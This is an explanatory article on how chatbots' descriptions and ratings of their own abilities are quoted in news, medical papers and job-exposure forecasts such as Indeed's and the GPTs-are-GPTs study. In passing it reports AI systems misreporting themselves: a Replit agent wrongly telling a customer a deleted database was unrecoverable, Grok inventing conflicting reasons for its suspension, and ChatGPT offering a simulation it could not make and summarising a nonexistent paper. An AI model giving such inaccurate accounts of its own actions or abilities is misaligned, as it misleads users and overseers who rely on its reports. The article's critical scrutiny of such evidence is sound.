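# Language models' descriptions of their own abilities as evidence in forecasts and journalism

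## What a model's description of itself is, and where it comes from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People ask chatbots what they are, what they are good at and which jobs they could do. Some of the answers end up in news stories, company documents and forecasts as evidence of what AI can do.

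*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) is a report on AI and jobs by Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. To explain what AI is, the staff wrote on the first page that ChatGPT "describes itself" as a model that "generates human-like text by predicting the most likely next words". The description is correct. Any introductory textbook has a similar one, and ChatGPT's probably came from text of that sort. The report has more than seventy footnotes but none for this sentence, so a reader cannot tell which version of ChatGPT produced the description or what the question was.

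A *self-description* is any statement by a model about what it is or what it can do. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) uses the related term "self-reports" for a model's statements about its nature, inner workings or behaviour. The Senate report relies little on the self-description it contains and much more on a later passage, in which the staff had an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate thousands of work tasks and turned the ratings into a forecast of nearly 100 million lost jobs. Those ratings were not self-descriptions, because the staff had asked about AI technology of every sort, including automated machines, rather than about GPT-4.1 itself.

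### Four kinds of statement

Such statements are easy to confuse, so the table separates them into four kinds, with an invented example of each. In the last row, an *agent* is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or running code.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| A model states an ability | "I can read a scanned contract and list every date in it." | Give the model scanned contracts whose dates a person has already listed, and count how many it finds. |
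| A model grades its own skill (a *self-rating*) | "Contract review: 4 out of 5." | Fix in advance what share of correct answers a 4 stands for, then run a test of contract review. |
| A model rates AI in general | "AI could fully automate the scheduling of dental appointments." | Have AI systems schedule appointments at real practices, and have the staff there judge the results. |
| An agent reports on finished work | "I fixed the billing error and all 42 tests pass." | Run the 42 tests and read the log of the agent's actions. |

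Some of these descriptions are easier to check than others. "I can" doesn't specify how often or in which product, and a model may handle scanned pages well inside an app that does not accept them. A self-rating has no unit, so a 4 can't be called wrong until someone defines what a 4 means, although a test can still show whether the model ranks its own skills in the right order. A *model rater* is a language model that someone uses to score whether AI in general can do a listed task. Testing the rater is not enough to check its scores, because GPT-4.1 might fail at a task that another system does well. If the scores cover the next ten years, as they did in the Senate report, part of the check also has to wait. The agent's report is the easiest to check, provided someone kept the log.

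*Measured performance* is the share of tasks a model completes correctly when tested. *In-advance confidence* is the probability of success the model states before it tries a task. *After-the-fact confidence* is the probability it states that work it has finished is correct. Suppose a model gives itself an 80% chance of success, on average, before starting 100 spreadsheet problems, and then solves 55. Its measured performance is 55%, and its *overconfidence*, the amount by which its average prediction exceeds its performance, is 25 percentage points. Its predictions might still be useful if it gave higher probabilities to the problems it solved than to those it failed, an ability called *discrimination*.

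Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on short programming problems. For newer models, they had to switch off the hidden reasoning that comes before an answer, because a model could otherwise solve the whole problem before making its prediction.

### Where the words come from

A language model answers questions about itself by the same process it uses to answer questions about volcanoes. That process starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. People wrote that text before the model existed, so its passages about AI mostly concern earlier models and fictional robots.

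Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tracked self-descriptions through the training of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers publish intermediate versions. Pythia's training text, 383 billion tokens (roughly word-sized pieces), does not contain the phrase "as an AI language model". In 42,500 sampled continuations, a Pythia model referred to itself as an AI only 62 times, and Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. OLMo 2 learned from newer text that includes chatbot transcripts. Before any further training, it could write lines in which an AI says "I", but 74% of them came when the prompt had set up a story about a chatbot, so the model was mostly writing lines for a character.

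*Post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes that. Developers train the model on example conversations, then push it towards the answers that people, or a scoring model, prefer. The example conversations for OLMo 2 contain about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with four trillion in pretraining. But the phrase "as an AI language model" appears in them about 2,664 times per billion tokens, compared with 0.28 times in a close stand-in for the pretraining text. After training on these conversations, the share of continuations in which the model spoke as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%.

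Šekrst's questions were about consciousness, and the models are tiny by commercial standards, so the counts show where the models' wording comes from but cannot show whether claims about ability are accurate. One of the counted phrases, "I don't have access", often begins a chatbot's account of what it cannot do. It is about seven times as frequent in the example conversations as in the pretraining text. A model trained on such conversations may state a limit because the examples did, and may keep stating it after the developer has added the missing tool.

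Post-training also teaches models things that nobody intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several faults of the open model Tülu 3 to patterns in its post-training data, such as a broad concept being represented by only a narrow set of examples. Models' common mistakes about their own identity may have a similar origin. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) uses the term "capabilities confusion" for the kind of identity mistake that matters most to a forecaster, in which a model claims an ability that belongs to a different model.

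A model's description of itself can also come from the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps use one to give Claude current information about Anthropic's models and products, and the version for Claude Opus 5 is public. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model its name, a list of its sibling models, and an account of how Anthropic suspended two of them in June 2026 to comply with export controls. These events happened after the model's training text ends, and Anthropic wrote that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". In another prompt, from Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company told Claude that it "does not know further details about Anthropic's products or their capabilities".

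Part of what a chatbot tells a journalist about itself may be a paragraph its maker wrote. Developers who connect to Claude directly, without the app, do not get Anthropic's prompt, and when the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude 4 Opus that way which model it was, the reply was much vaguer. Outsiders also cannot fully reconstruct what text a model was given. Anthropic leaves the descriptions of the model's tools out of the prompts it publishes, as Willison pointed out in April 2026, and it does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on.

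The Opus 5 prompt also explains that a safeguard can reroute a question, so a user who has selected Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model, may get a reply from Opus 5 instead. Users can also switch models partway through a conversation. An article that quotes Claude Fable on its own abilities may therefore be quoting a different model.

The wording of the question also has a large effect. Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 assistant each of several questions 25 times. It answered no 23 times when asked "Are you conscious?", but only 15 times when told to answer in one word without hedging. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times. Invisible formatting matters too. Removing the markers that show whose turn it is to speak reduced the share of continuations in which the model spoke as an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%.

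Models' judgements of their own abilities are also unstable. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) asked models whether they could do a task, then altered the task slightly and asked again. Every model changed its judgement in more than 45% of cases. Asking a model whether it can do a task is also a different prompt from asking it to do the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), Mixtral, an older model, reported no confidence in handling images and other non-text input, but then answered over half of such requests without mentioning any limitation. GPT-4's questionnaire answers mostly matched its behaviour.

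The rest of the variation comes from chance. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. This is how the same plain question to the same OLMo 2 assistant could produce 23 denials of being conscious and two affirmations. A reporter who asked once would have had roughly a one-in-twelve chance of getting a yes.

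### Why a model has no record of its own test results

A model's training normally gives it no information about its own test scores, because the developer tests the model after training has fixed the numbers inside it. The results go into a document for human readers and are not fed back into the model. For example, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the end of Claude Opus 5's training knowledge at May 2026, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests Anthropic ran on the model before release, is dated 24 July. The training text could, however, contain the published scores of the model's predecessors.

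Some post-training rewards a model for solving problems, which adjusts it towards whatever worked, but this too leaves no tally that the model could later look up. Each new conversation starts from the same fixed numbers plus whatever text the operator and the user supply. That text can change a model's decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine paid programming jobs, with a penalty for failure, and left the earlier jobs and their outcomes in the conversation. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, used that record to turn down more work and earned more, while others kept accepting nearly every job.

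A chatbot with web search can get around this by finding its own system card, but it is then repeating the developer's figures, and a writer would do better to cite the card directly. Some chatbots also keep notes between conversations. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026, memory is on by default for individual Claude plans. Such notes come from one person's chats, so they would contain test results only if that person had brought them up.

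### How much a model can know about itself

Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, argued against trusting chatbots' descriptions of themselves in an August 2025 article, which WIRED also ran under the title *Why You Can't Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself*. He says that asking a chatbot about itself wrongly assumes there is someone there to answer. A chatbot, he writes, is a text generator whose knowledge was fixed in training, and any newer information has to come from the prompt or a search. When a user asks what it can do, it produces an educated guess based on what people wrote about the limits of earlier models. It also has no access to the rest of the product, such as a separate filter that blocks certain answers. The user's worry can affect the reply too, so someone who asks in a panic whether everything is gone is more likely to be told that it is.

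Edwards used two recent cases. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit wrongly told a customer that a deleted database could not be recovered. In the other, the social network X had briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Daily Beast reported that Grok told one user the suspension had never happened and gave another a political reason for it. PC Gamer quoted Musk as saying that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

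The Grok case is good evidence about questions like "why did that happen to you?", where the cause lies outside the model and the model has no access to it. It is weaker evidence about questions like "can you do this?", because a model with no record of its past results could still have some ability to distinguish hard questions from easy ones, just as a student who has never seen her marks may still know she is about to fail an exam.

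Some evidence suggests that language models have a sense of their own knowledge and behaviour. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which larger models were better at evaluating their own answers, and in which researchers found internal signals that separate names a model knows from names it does not. Altering those signals changed how often the model invented facts. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four models could either answer a science question directly or search first, and they searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on the questions they ended up getting wrong. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* makes the strongest claim, that models can access facts about themselves that nobody could derive from their training data. But even in that study, models did badly at predicting their own behaviour on longer tasks such as writing a story.

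Edwards is right about where the words come from, but that does not show they are uninformative. Experiments are needed to determine how much usable knowledge they contain, and early results are mixed. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, though most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Daniel Oppenheimer, in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, suggested that chatbots might judge themselves better after "thousands or millions of trials". *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) compared 20 models and found that they had a fair idea of what language models in general can do, but very little idea of what set each one apart. That would make Claude's estimate of its own chances on a question about as informative about Google's Gemini as about Claude.

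## How often news and forecasts quote a model about itself

There may be no published count of how often journalists quote a model on its own abilities. The nearest thing to one is a Spanish bachelor's thesis, *Generación automatizada de contenidos informativos* (Vallés Esteve, 2023). Vallés Esteve collected the first 200 Google News results for "ChatGPT" and "periodismo" (journalism) from the 135 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The articles came from 96 outlets. For each article, Vallés Esteve recorded the number and type of sources cited and whether the writer had used ChatGPT to show readers how it worked.

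Of the 200 articles, 36 cited no source, and 17 of those used ChatGPT, often for an "interview". The table in the thesis's annex marks 52 of the 200 articles (26%) as using ChatGPT, though the thesis does not give this total.

The category includes any sample of ChatGPT's writing, so that figure is not the share of articles that quote ChatGPT about itself. One headline in the annex, from El Economista in January 2023, was a direct quotation from ChatGPT saying it could not completely replace a journalist. Three others concerned ChatGPT's own account of why it couldn't yet take over from journalists, its limits as a reporting tool, and its lack of autonomy in making decisions. So at least four of the 200 articles quoted ChatGPT on what it could or couldn't do, and at most 52 did if the coding is right. All four headlines are about limits, perhaps because people writing about ChatGPT and journalism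 were thinking of their own jobs.

The coding seems slightly inaccurate. Among the articles without sources, the annex marks 18 as using ChatGPT, not 17. On 17 February 2023, Business Insider's Spanish edition and El Colombiano both covered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told a journalist that it wanted to be human. Vallés Esteve marked only the Business Insider article as using ChatGPT. The two articles may differ enough to justify this, but the thesis mentions no second coder who could have checked.

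The sample is also unusual. As Vallés Esteve points out, 33 of the articles came from a single outlet, Computer Hoy, and Google's ranking determined which articles were in the first 200. ChatGPT was new at the time, so trying it out was newsworthy. The share in ordinary coverage in 2026 could be much lower, or higher.

Vallés Esteve sorted 313 sources into categories such as experts, politicians and other media, but ChatGPT was not one of them, so an article that consisted entirely of ChatGPT's answers was counted as having no sources. Any study that counts only human sources will miss quoted chatbots. Counting human-like language in AI coverage can't substitute for counting quotations, because a reporter can write that a chatbot "thinks" without quoting it, or quote it at length in neutral language.

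Medical journals also published conversations with ChatGPT in 2023. Reviewers have counted the early papers, but not the conversations. For *A SWOT (Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities, and Threats) Analysis of ChatGPT*, Gödde, Nöhl and colleagues (2023) searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers mentioning ChatGPT between December 2022 and March 2023. They found 178 and kept 160. One author categorised each paper, a second reviewed the result, and a third settled disagreements. Nineteen of the papers (11.9%) used ChatGPT for at least part of their text. That figure covers every kind of use, including drafting a paragraph on another subject, and it omits 11 papers that the team excluded because they were written with ChatGPT but not about it.

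So many doctors may have asked the chatbot because there were few test results to quote and it would answer any question in seconds. Of the reviewers' 160 papers, 128 contained no empirical data, and 77 were short pieces such as editorials and letters. *Exploring the role of ChatGPT in patient care (diagnosis and treatment)* covers 118 articles, mostly opinion pieces, commentaries and reviews. It also cites an earlier count by Levin and colleagues, who found 42 articles from ChatGPT's first 69 days, only one of them a research article.

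### What the quotations are for

Some of these quotations are just entertainment. In August 2026, for TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*, Becca Caddy asked four chatbots which science-fiction AI they were most like. Caddy asked because the models' training text includes science fiction, but nobody is likely to base a forecast on the answers.

Others show how a product behaves. *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence* (Eysenbach, 2023) contains an unedited interview with ChatGPT about medical education. Eysenbach founded the company that publishes the journal it appeared in. ChatGPT offered interactive simulations to teach students about diabetes, so Eysenbach asked for one. The reply described an animated diagram. When asked to produce the diagram, ChatGPT replied that it could not create visual diagrams or animations. Eysenbach then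 asked several times for a simulation in text, and objected that the result read like a textbook. ChatGPT's next reply described what it had supplied as "more of an informational overview". ChatGPT had also summarised a research article that turned out not to exist.

That exchange is more informative than the original offer because Eysenbach kept asking for what had been offered, which most interviewers didn't do. *Exploring the clinical capabilities and limitations of ChatGPT* (Li, 2023), a letter to a surgery journal, uses ChatGPT's own list of three shortcomings (immature technology, biased data and risks to privacy) to answer whether it will soon replace doctors. *Big hype about ChapGPT in medicine*, a German article on heart-rhythm medicine, quotes a much more confident reply, in which ChatGPT claims that it can support diagnosis and develop treatment plans. The article sets that claim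 against the risk of invented facts. Both replies describe the same product in the same few months, and a writer could have used either to make the opposite case.

In their introduction, Gödde and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its role in medical literature and printed the answer, which began with "quick access to information on a wide range of medical topics" and then listed help with articles and data analysis. Their next sentence starts "Although these features are promising", as if the answer had established that the features exist. Their abstract gives much the same list, in the same order and partly in the same words, without attributing it to ChatGPT, so someone who reads only the abstract would take it for the reviewers' own finding.

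Later reviews can treat an interview with a model as a study. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Medicine* has a table of published work on ChatGPT, and one row is an investigation of ChatGPT's uses in healthcare "via an interview", with its own list of strengths and limitations. ChatGPT also helped to write *Overview of Early ChatGPT's Presence in Medical Literature*, a review that calls ChatGPT "an essential tool in the medical field".

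The best-known format in the general press is to ask a chatbot whose job it will take. El Economista did so nine days after ChatGPT's release. Fortune published *We asked ChatGPT which jobs it thinks it will replace* (Pringle, 2023) in February 2023. Asked "Which jobs do you think ChatGPT will replace?", ChatGPT said it could not predict the future, then listed tasks that technology like it might automate: data entry, customer service, translation and report writing. Fortune's headline presented this as bad news for data entry professionals and reporters.

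The article has a joking tone, and Pringle says ChatGPT answered "coyly". But Pringle also writes that it "revealed" which roles it was likely to take over and "noted" that its effect on the job market would be a "net positive". People normally use those verbs for things that are true. Pringle reports no attempt to have ChatGPT do any of the listed tasks, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so the list of threatened jobs rests on ChatGPT's answer alone.

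Reporters had a similar problem in August 2025, when X suspended Grok's account. At first neither X nor xAI gave an official reason, and Grok's posts were the only explanation available. Judging by an adapted copy of the story, NBC News Clone's *xAI's Grok offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline*, NBC News put Grok's explanations in its headline. The plural "explanations" was a fair warning that Grok had given more than one, but someone who read only the headline would still have thought the cause was political.

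Other outlets handled the same posts differently. AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) focused on the conflict between the explanations. Gizmodo printed two of them together, "inappropriate posts" and a statement about genocide in Gaza, and said it couldn't verify the screenshots of the second. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes Grok calling the reason unclear but then giving one, citing what "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts". The Daily Beast wrote that Grok had "admitted" to hate speech, which treats one of the explanations as true. The contradictory explanations came in several languages, according to Amin's *Why Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X* (2025), and Musk later called the incident a "dumb error".

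The Grok stories are the clearest examples of newsrooms using a chatbot as a source on itself, but they would not belong in a count of ability claims.

One example that does concern ability is The Stochastic Parrot's *The Self-Assessment* (September 2026), an editorial on a site that describes itself as machine-run. The site asked 23 models who had made them, what they did best and how they would rate themselves, then compared the ratings with its own tests. Mistral Medium 3.5 rated itself 9 out of 10 for resisting pressure from users, but changed its answer in 17 of 58 test conversations. Across 21 models, the rank correlation between self-rating and measured resistance was 0.33, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. With so few models, 0.33 could be due to chance. The site is a weak source because it is automated and marks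 models with the help of another model, but it did publish the self-ratings alongside test results that readers can compare them with.

### Companies and forecasters

AI companies also publish their models' statements about themselves, but the well-known cases concern preferences and welfare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, includes an outside group's interviews with the model as part of an assessment of its possible welfare. In November 2025 the company promised to interview its models before retiring them and to record any preferences they expressed. Anthropic's system cards rely on tests and on the judgement of staff and outside experts to assess what a model can do. This also makes commercial sense, since customers can compare benchmark scores with a rival's but can do little with a model's favourable description of its own abilities.

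Companies that use AI but don't make it may be less careful. The Spanish sample includes an article about using ChatGPT in a business, from a business blog run by the telecoms company Telefónica. Its only named source was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Vallés Esteve marked the article as also using ChatGPT. It is as unclear how often launch posts and investor documents quote a model on its abilities as it is how often newspapers do.

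The main trackers of AI capability use task results, benchmark scores and expert opinion rather than models' descriptions of themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and checks how AI agents perform on the same tasks. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. For the largest expert survey, published in January 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when they expected AI to reach various milestones.

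None of these methods uses a model's description of its own abilities, but they can still go wrong. A benchmark may leak into a model's training text, and researchers may guess badly about the future.

Job forecasters have a harder time avoiding models' self-descriptions and ratings, because no benchmark covers all the tasks people do at work. The recruitment site Indeed, the Tony Blair Institute and the Senate committee's staff all used ratings from a model instead. So this kind of evidence seems to matter least in forecasts of AI's future abilities and most in forecasts of their effect on jobs.

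### Newsroom rules, and the case for quoting

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms follow, added an entry on ChatGPT in 2023. *AP Style Rules for ChatGPT, “Woke” and More* (PR Newswire, 2023) reports that the entry says such tools "are often factually incorrect". AP also told journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, in guidance that Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. "Coyly" and "admitted" would both go against that guidance. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the May 2026 edition has a new entry on AI agents, which advises journalists to explain what the agent is used for.

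AP's most useful rule here, as reported by the journalism institute Poynter (2023), is to avoid quoting company representatives on the power of their technology without providing a check. A chatbot's description of itself deserves the same treatment, since the company may have written part of it. Barrett sets out AP's rules for its own staff, who may experiment cautiously with ChatGPT but must treat the output of such tools as unvetted source material. A reporter who followed that rule could still quote ChatGPT on which jobs it will replace, but would have to check the answer before relying on it.

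There is still a good argument for quoting chatbots. More than a billion people use AI, and many ask it what it can do. Its answers are part of the product, like the instructions on a box, so wrong answers are worth reporting. That is why Eysenbach's exchange about the diagram and AFP's story about Grok's conflicting explanations are valuable. Both writers claimed only that the chatbot had produced certain words, and the transcript or the posts were enough to prove it.

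The argument fails if the writer needs the model's words to be true. Even to support the modest claim that the model said them, readers need to know which product and version the reporter used, the date, and the exact question. Asking more than once also helps. Eysenbach gave the release date of the ChatGPT version and left the replies unedited. Pringle gave the question but not the version or the number of attempts.

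### What a sound count would need

A search for stories about chatbots' answers could turn up all the press examples above, but it would leave out stories in which nobody asked a chatbot anything. Even many more such examples would therefore not show how common the practice is.

To get a sound count, researchers would start with a full list of eligible articles, called a sampling frame, such as everything that 50 named outlets published about AI in a given year. They would draw articles from it at random and choose a denominator. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled articles use a model's self-description as evidence. That is 2% of AI articles, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. But if only 250 of the 1,000 make any claim about what AI can do, the same 20 articles are 8% of those where such evidence could have appeared. The second figure is more useful to someone who wants to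 know what evidence is used to support claims about AI.

The researchers would then need a coding rule strict enough to separate the four kinds of statement. One possible rule requires an article to meet three conditions. The table applies it to Pringle's article and to Fierce Sensors' *We asked ChatGPT for advice*, a feature on AI and careers that prints the writer's whole interview with ChatGPT.

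| Condition | Pringle | Fierce Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| The article reports a model's own output. | Yes. It quotes ChatGPT throughout. | Yes. It prints the full conversation with GPT-4. |
| The output concerns what that model or product can or can't do. | Yes. The question names ChatGPT, and the answer refers to "technology like me". | No. The questions and answers are about AI in general. |
| The writer uses the output to support a claim about AI's abilities. | Yes. The headline and the list of threatened jobs rest on it. | No. The writer calls the answers boring and interviews experts instead. |
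| Result | Counts | Does not count |

The two headlines are nearly interchangeable, so a researcher who coded by headline would probably have put both articles in the same category.

The third condition leaves the most room for argument. A different coder could decide that Pringle's article is a joke and that readers weren't meant to believe the list, so a count needs a second coder who works without seeing the first one's decisions. Simple agreement is a poor measure of success when what they are looking for is rare. If each coder marked 20 articles out of 1,000 and they never chose the same one, they would still agree on 960 articles, or 96%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be about −0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

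## Job forecasts in which a model rates what AI can do

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists more than 19,000 work tasks. Many of them, such as involving parent volunteers in kindergarten activities, would be hard to turn into a test, so some forecasters instead have a language model rate AI's ability to do them.

These forecasts all follow roughly the same procedure. The forecaster takes a list of tasks or skills and prompts a model to rate each one, for instance from "poor" to "excellent". The forecaster then sets a threshold, such as "good or better", and works out how much of each job meets it. The headline figure is the total across jobs, weighted by how many people do each one. The figure for a single job is its *exposure score*, an estimate of how much of the job's task list AI could do or speed up. People often misread it as a forecast of job losses.

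The threshold matters a great deal. Imagine a job with ten tasks that take equal time. A model rates its ability as "excellent" at two of them, "good" at six and "poor" at two. The job is 80% exposed if "good or better" counts and 20% exposed if only "excellent" counts. If 100,000 people do this job, the same ten ratings can produce any of these results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count tasks rated "good" or better | The job is 80% exposed |
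| Count only tasks rated "excellent" | The job is 20% exposed |
| Count everyone in a job that is at least half exposed at "good or better" | 100,000 workers are highly exposed |
| Treat the share of tasks rated "good" or better as the share of jobs lost | AI replaces 80,000 jobs |
| Assume AI halves the time for each task rated "good" or better | AI saves 40% of working time, equal to 40,000 workers |

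### The 2023 original

Economists had already scored jobs for exposure to automation using patents, expert forecasts and human raters. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) added a language model as a rater. The title is a pun on OpenAI's GPT models and "general-purpose technologies", economists' term for inventions like the steam engine that spread through the whole economy. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

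Under their rubric, the written instructions for rating, a task is exposed if a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering the quality. Quality counts as unchanged if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Raters labeled a task E1 if ChatGPT alone would be enough, E2 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and E0 if neither would work.

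An exposed task is one that a person could finish much faster with AI. The team did not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one, and they did not predict when either would happen.

The share of a job rated as exposed depends heavily on the weight given to E2. Suppose that two of the invented job's ten tasks are E1 and six are E2. The job is 20% exposed if only E1 tasks count, 50% if each E2 task counts as half, and 80% if E2 tasks count in full. In the paper's human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed when only E1 counted, and up to 49% did when E2 counted in full. The 19% in the paper's abstract comes from counting E2 as half.

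The human raters were the authors and a group of contractors who had already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew what the models could do, but the authors admit that they did not come from a wide range of occupations. An early version of GPT-4 rated the full list of tasks using a similar rubric. The rubric described a model like the older GPT-3.5 models that ran ChatGPT at the time, so GPT-4 was not rating itself. The team also adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its answers closer to a set of human answers, so the agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters is not fully independent.

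GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 80.8% of tasks when judging whether ChatGPT alone would halve the time a task takes. But each marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed, and two raters who marked that many at random would agree on about 75%. The correlation between their answers was just 0.22. They agreed on 82.1% of tasks when judging whether a task was exposed at all, including through extra software. Chance agreement there would be about 50%, and the correlation was 0.65. GPT-4 was therefore a fair substitute for the human raters in judging what future software might make possible, but a poor one in judging what ChatGPT could already do. GPT-4 also changed its label for about a quarter of the tasks when the team gave it a second version of the rubric.

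Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged these problems. They treated the human ratings as their main results and wrote that no set of ratings was the definitive truth. They also noted that their method rated barbers as fairly exposed because it did not weight tasks by their importance to the job. Later studies still used a model as a rater but relied much less on human raters.

### Indeed asks GPT-4 about itself

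In September 2023, Indeed Hiring Lab, the recruitment site's research arm, asked GPT-4 to rate its own ability in 48 families of skills as poor, fair, good or excellent. The researchers had sorted more than 2,600 skills from job postings into these families. Every skill received its family's rating, so a single rating covered all 398 skills in healthcare and caregiving.

A job counted as highly exposed if GPT-4 rated itself good or excellent at 80% or more of the job's skills. By this measure, 19.8% of the postings on Indeed were highly exposed. The invented job would just qualify, but it would fall in the lowest group if only "excellent" ratings counted.

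The Hiring Lab compared the process to interviewing an expert that is "decidedly not human—and not always expert". The questions went through about twenty versions. In an early one, GPT-4 rated itself good at cooking, animal handling and repair work. Its explanations suggested it was rating its ability to advise amateurs, so the researchers added a sentence saying the skills were for doing a job, and the ratings changed.

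That was a sensible correction, but the researchers made it because the answers looked wrong to them. If GPT-4 had overrated its ability at something plausible, like bookkeeping, they would have had no reason to rewrite the question. The final ratings therefore reflect both GPT-4's answers and the researchers' own view of what it could do. The Hiring Lab also checked that its results were broadly consistent with studies by Pew Research Center, the International Labour Organization and others, but those studies also estimate exposure, so agreeing with them doesn't show whether GPT-4 can do the work.

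*Researchers asked ChatGPT to rate which job skills it performs best* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023), published in Fortune, reported that ChatGPT rated itself excellent in four skill families, good in 16, and fair or poor in 28. The headline described the method accurately but was less careful about the conclusion, adding that the answers "show what roles are most at risk". Indeed's chief executive, Chris Hyams, told Fortune that whether ChatGPT can do a job effectively "doesn't matter", because what counts is whether employers think it can. That may be true of hiring, but the study measures exposure by what ChatGPT can do, so his point is an odd defence of it.

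For the 2024 edition, Indeed Hiring Lab had GPT-4o rate more than 2,800 skills on three five-point scales: how well it could provide theoretical knowledge about the skill, how well it could solve problems using the skill, and how much the skill required physical presence. GPT-4o then used these ratings to rate how likely generative AI was to replace a person in performing the skill. The researchers ran the prompt 15 times and took the most common rating, or the lower one in a tie.

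They had also set the model's temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the most likely next token instead of drawing at random. Even so, only 48.9% of skills got the same replacement rating in all 15 runs, though most differences were one point. Data entry was "very likely" to be replaced in one run and "likely" in the other 14, so its final rating was "likely", and none of the more than 2,800 skills had a final rating of "very likely". The Hiring Lab wrote that this "proves the robustness of our approach". Repetition removes chance variation, but it doesn't correct consistent errors in GPT-4o's ratings. The researchers also adjusted the prompt whenever results "did not meet expectations".

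The 2024 study also does not clearly distinguish between a model rating itself and a model rating AI in general. The researchers asked GPT-4o about its own abilities, but their headline finding was about generative AI as a whole.

The World Economic Forum reused the ratings in *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025). The report's skills chapter comes mostly from a survey of employers, but one box, written with Indeed, uses GPT-4o's assessment "of its own ability". According to the box, 69% of the skills have a low or very low capacity for substitution by generative AI, 28.5% have a moderate capacity, and none has a very high one. The Forum was clear about where the ratings came from, but wrote that they "underscore the practical limitations of current GenAI models", as though someone had observed those limitations in a test.

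Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) said that it had mapped its skills onto the Forum's list and that the work "helped inform the backbone of skills assessments" in the report. Indeed's *AI* (2024), a report for employers, used the same ratings.

For the next edition, *How GenAI is Rewiring the DNA of Jobs*, Hering and Rojas (2025) had GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each rate 2,884 skills 15 times. They used the ratings for problem-solving and physical presence to place each skill in one of four categories, from "minimal" to "full" transformation, and concluded that generative AI could highly transform 26% of the jobs posted on Indeed. EdNC's *How much could AI change jobs?* reported that Indeed's economists "applied" the index to the skills, a wording that omits the models' role as raters.

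The descriptions of some categories go beyond what the ratings can support. In "hybrid transformation", for example, AI can supposedly carry out standard tasks "with high reliability". But a skill is put in that category if the two models rate AI's problem-solving as "good" and the need for physical presence as moderate or less, and nobody measured how reliably AI does the tasks. Hering and Rojas also quote the models' explanations as evidence, writing that generative AI's own "thinking" reveals its strengths in areas such as medical coding. Pringle also used the verb "reveal" for ChatGPT's answers in Fortune.

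The number of skills rated "very likely" to be replaced rose from zero in 2024 to 19 in 2025, which Hering and Rojas call "a significant signal of progress". They checked whether changed definitions could explain the general rise in ratings, found only 11 small edits, and were confident that the rise reflected real gains. AI did improve a great deal that year, but they had also switched to a different model for the ratings, and a more generous model would give higher scores even if AI had not improved.

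The researchers chose the two raters after rejecting other models, some of which gave unstable or "overly confident" results. They probably could not tell that a rating was overconfident without testing the model on the skill. If they judged by what seemed plausible, their own expectations helped set the level of the whole index.

### The Tony Blair Institute and its critics

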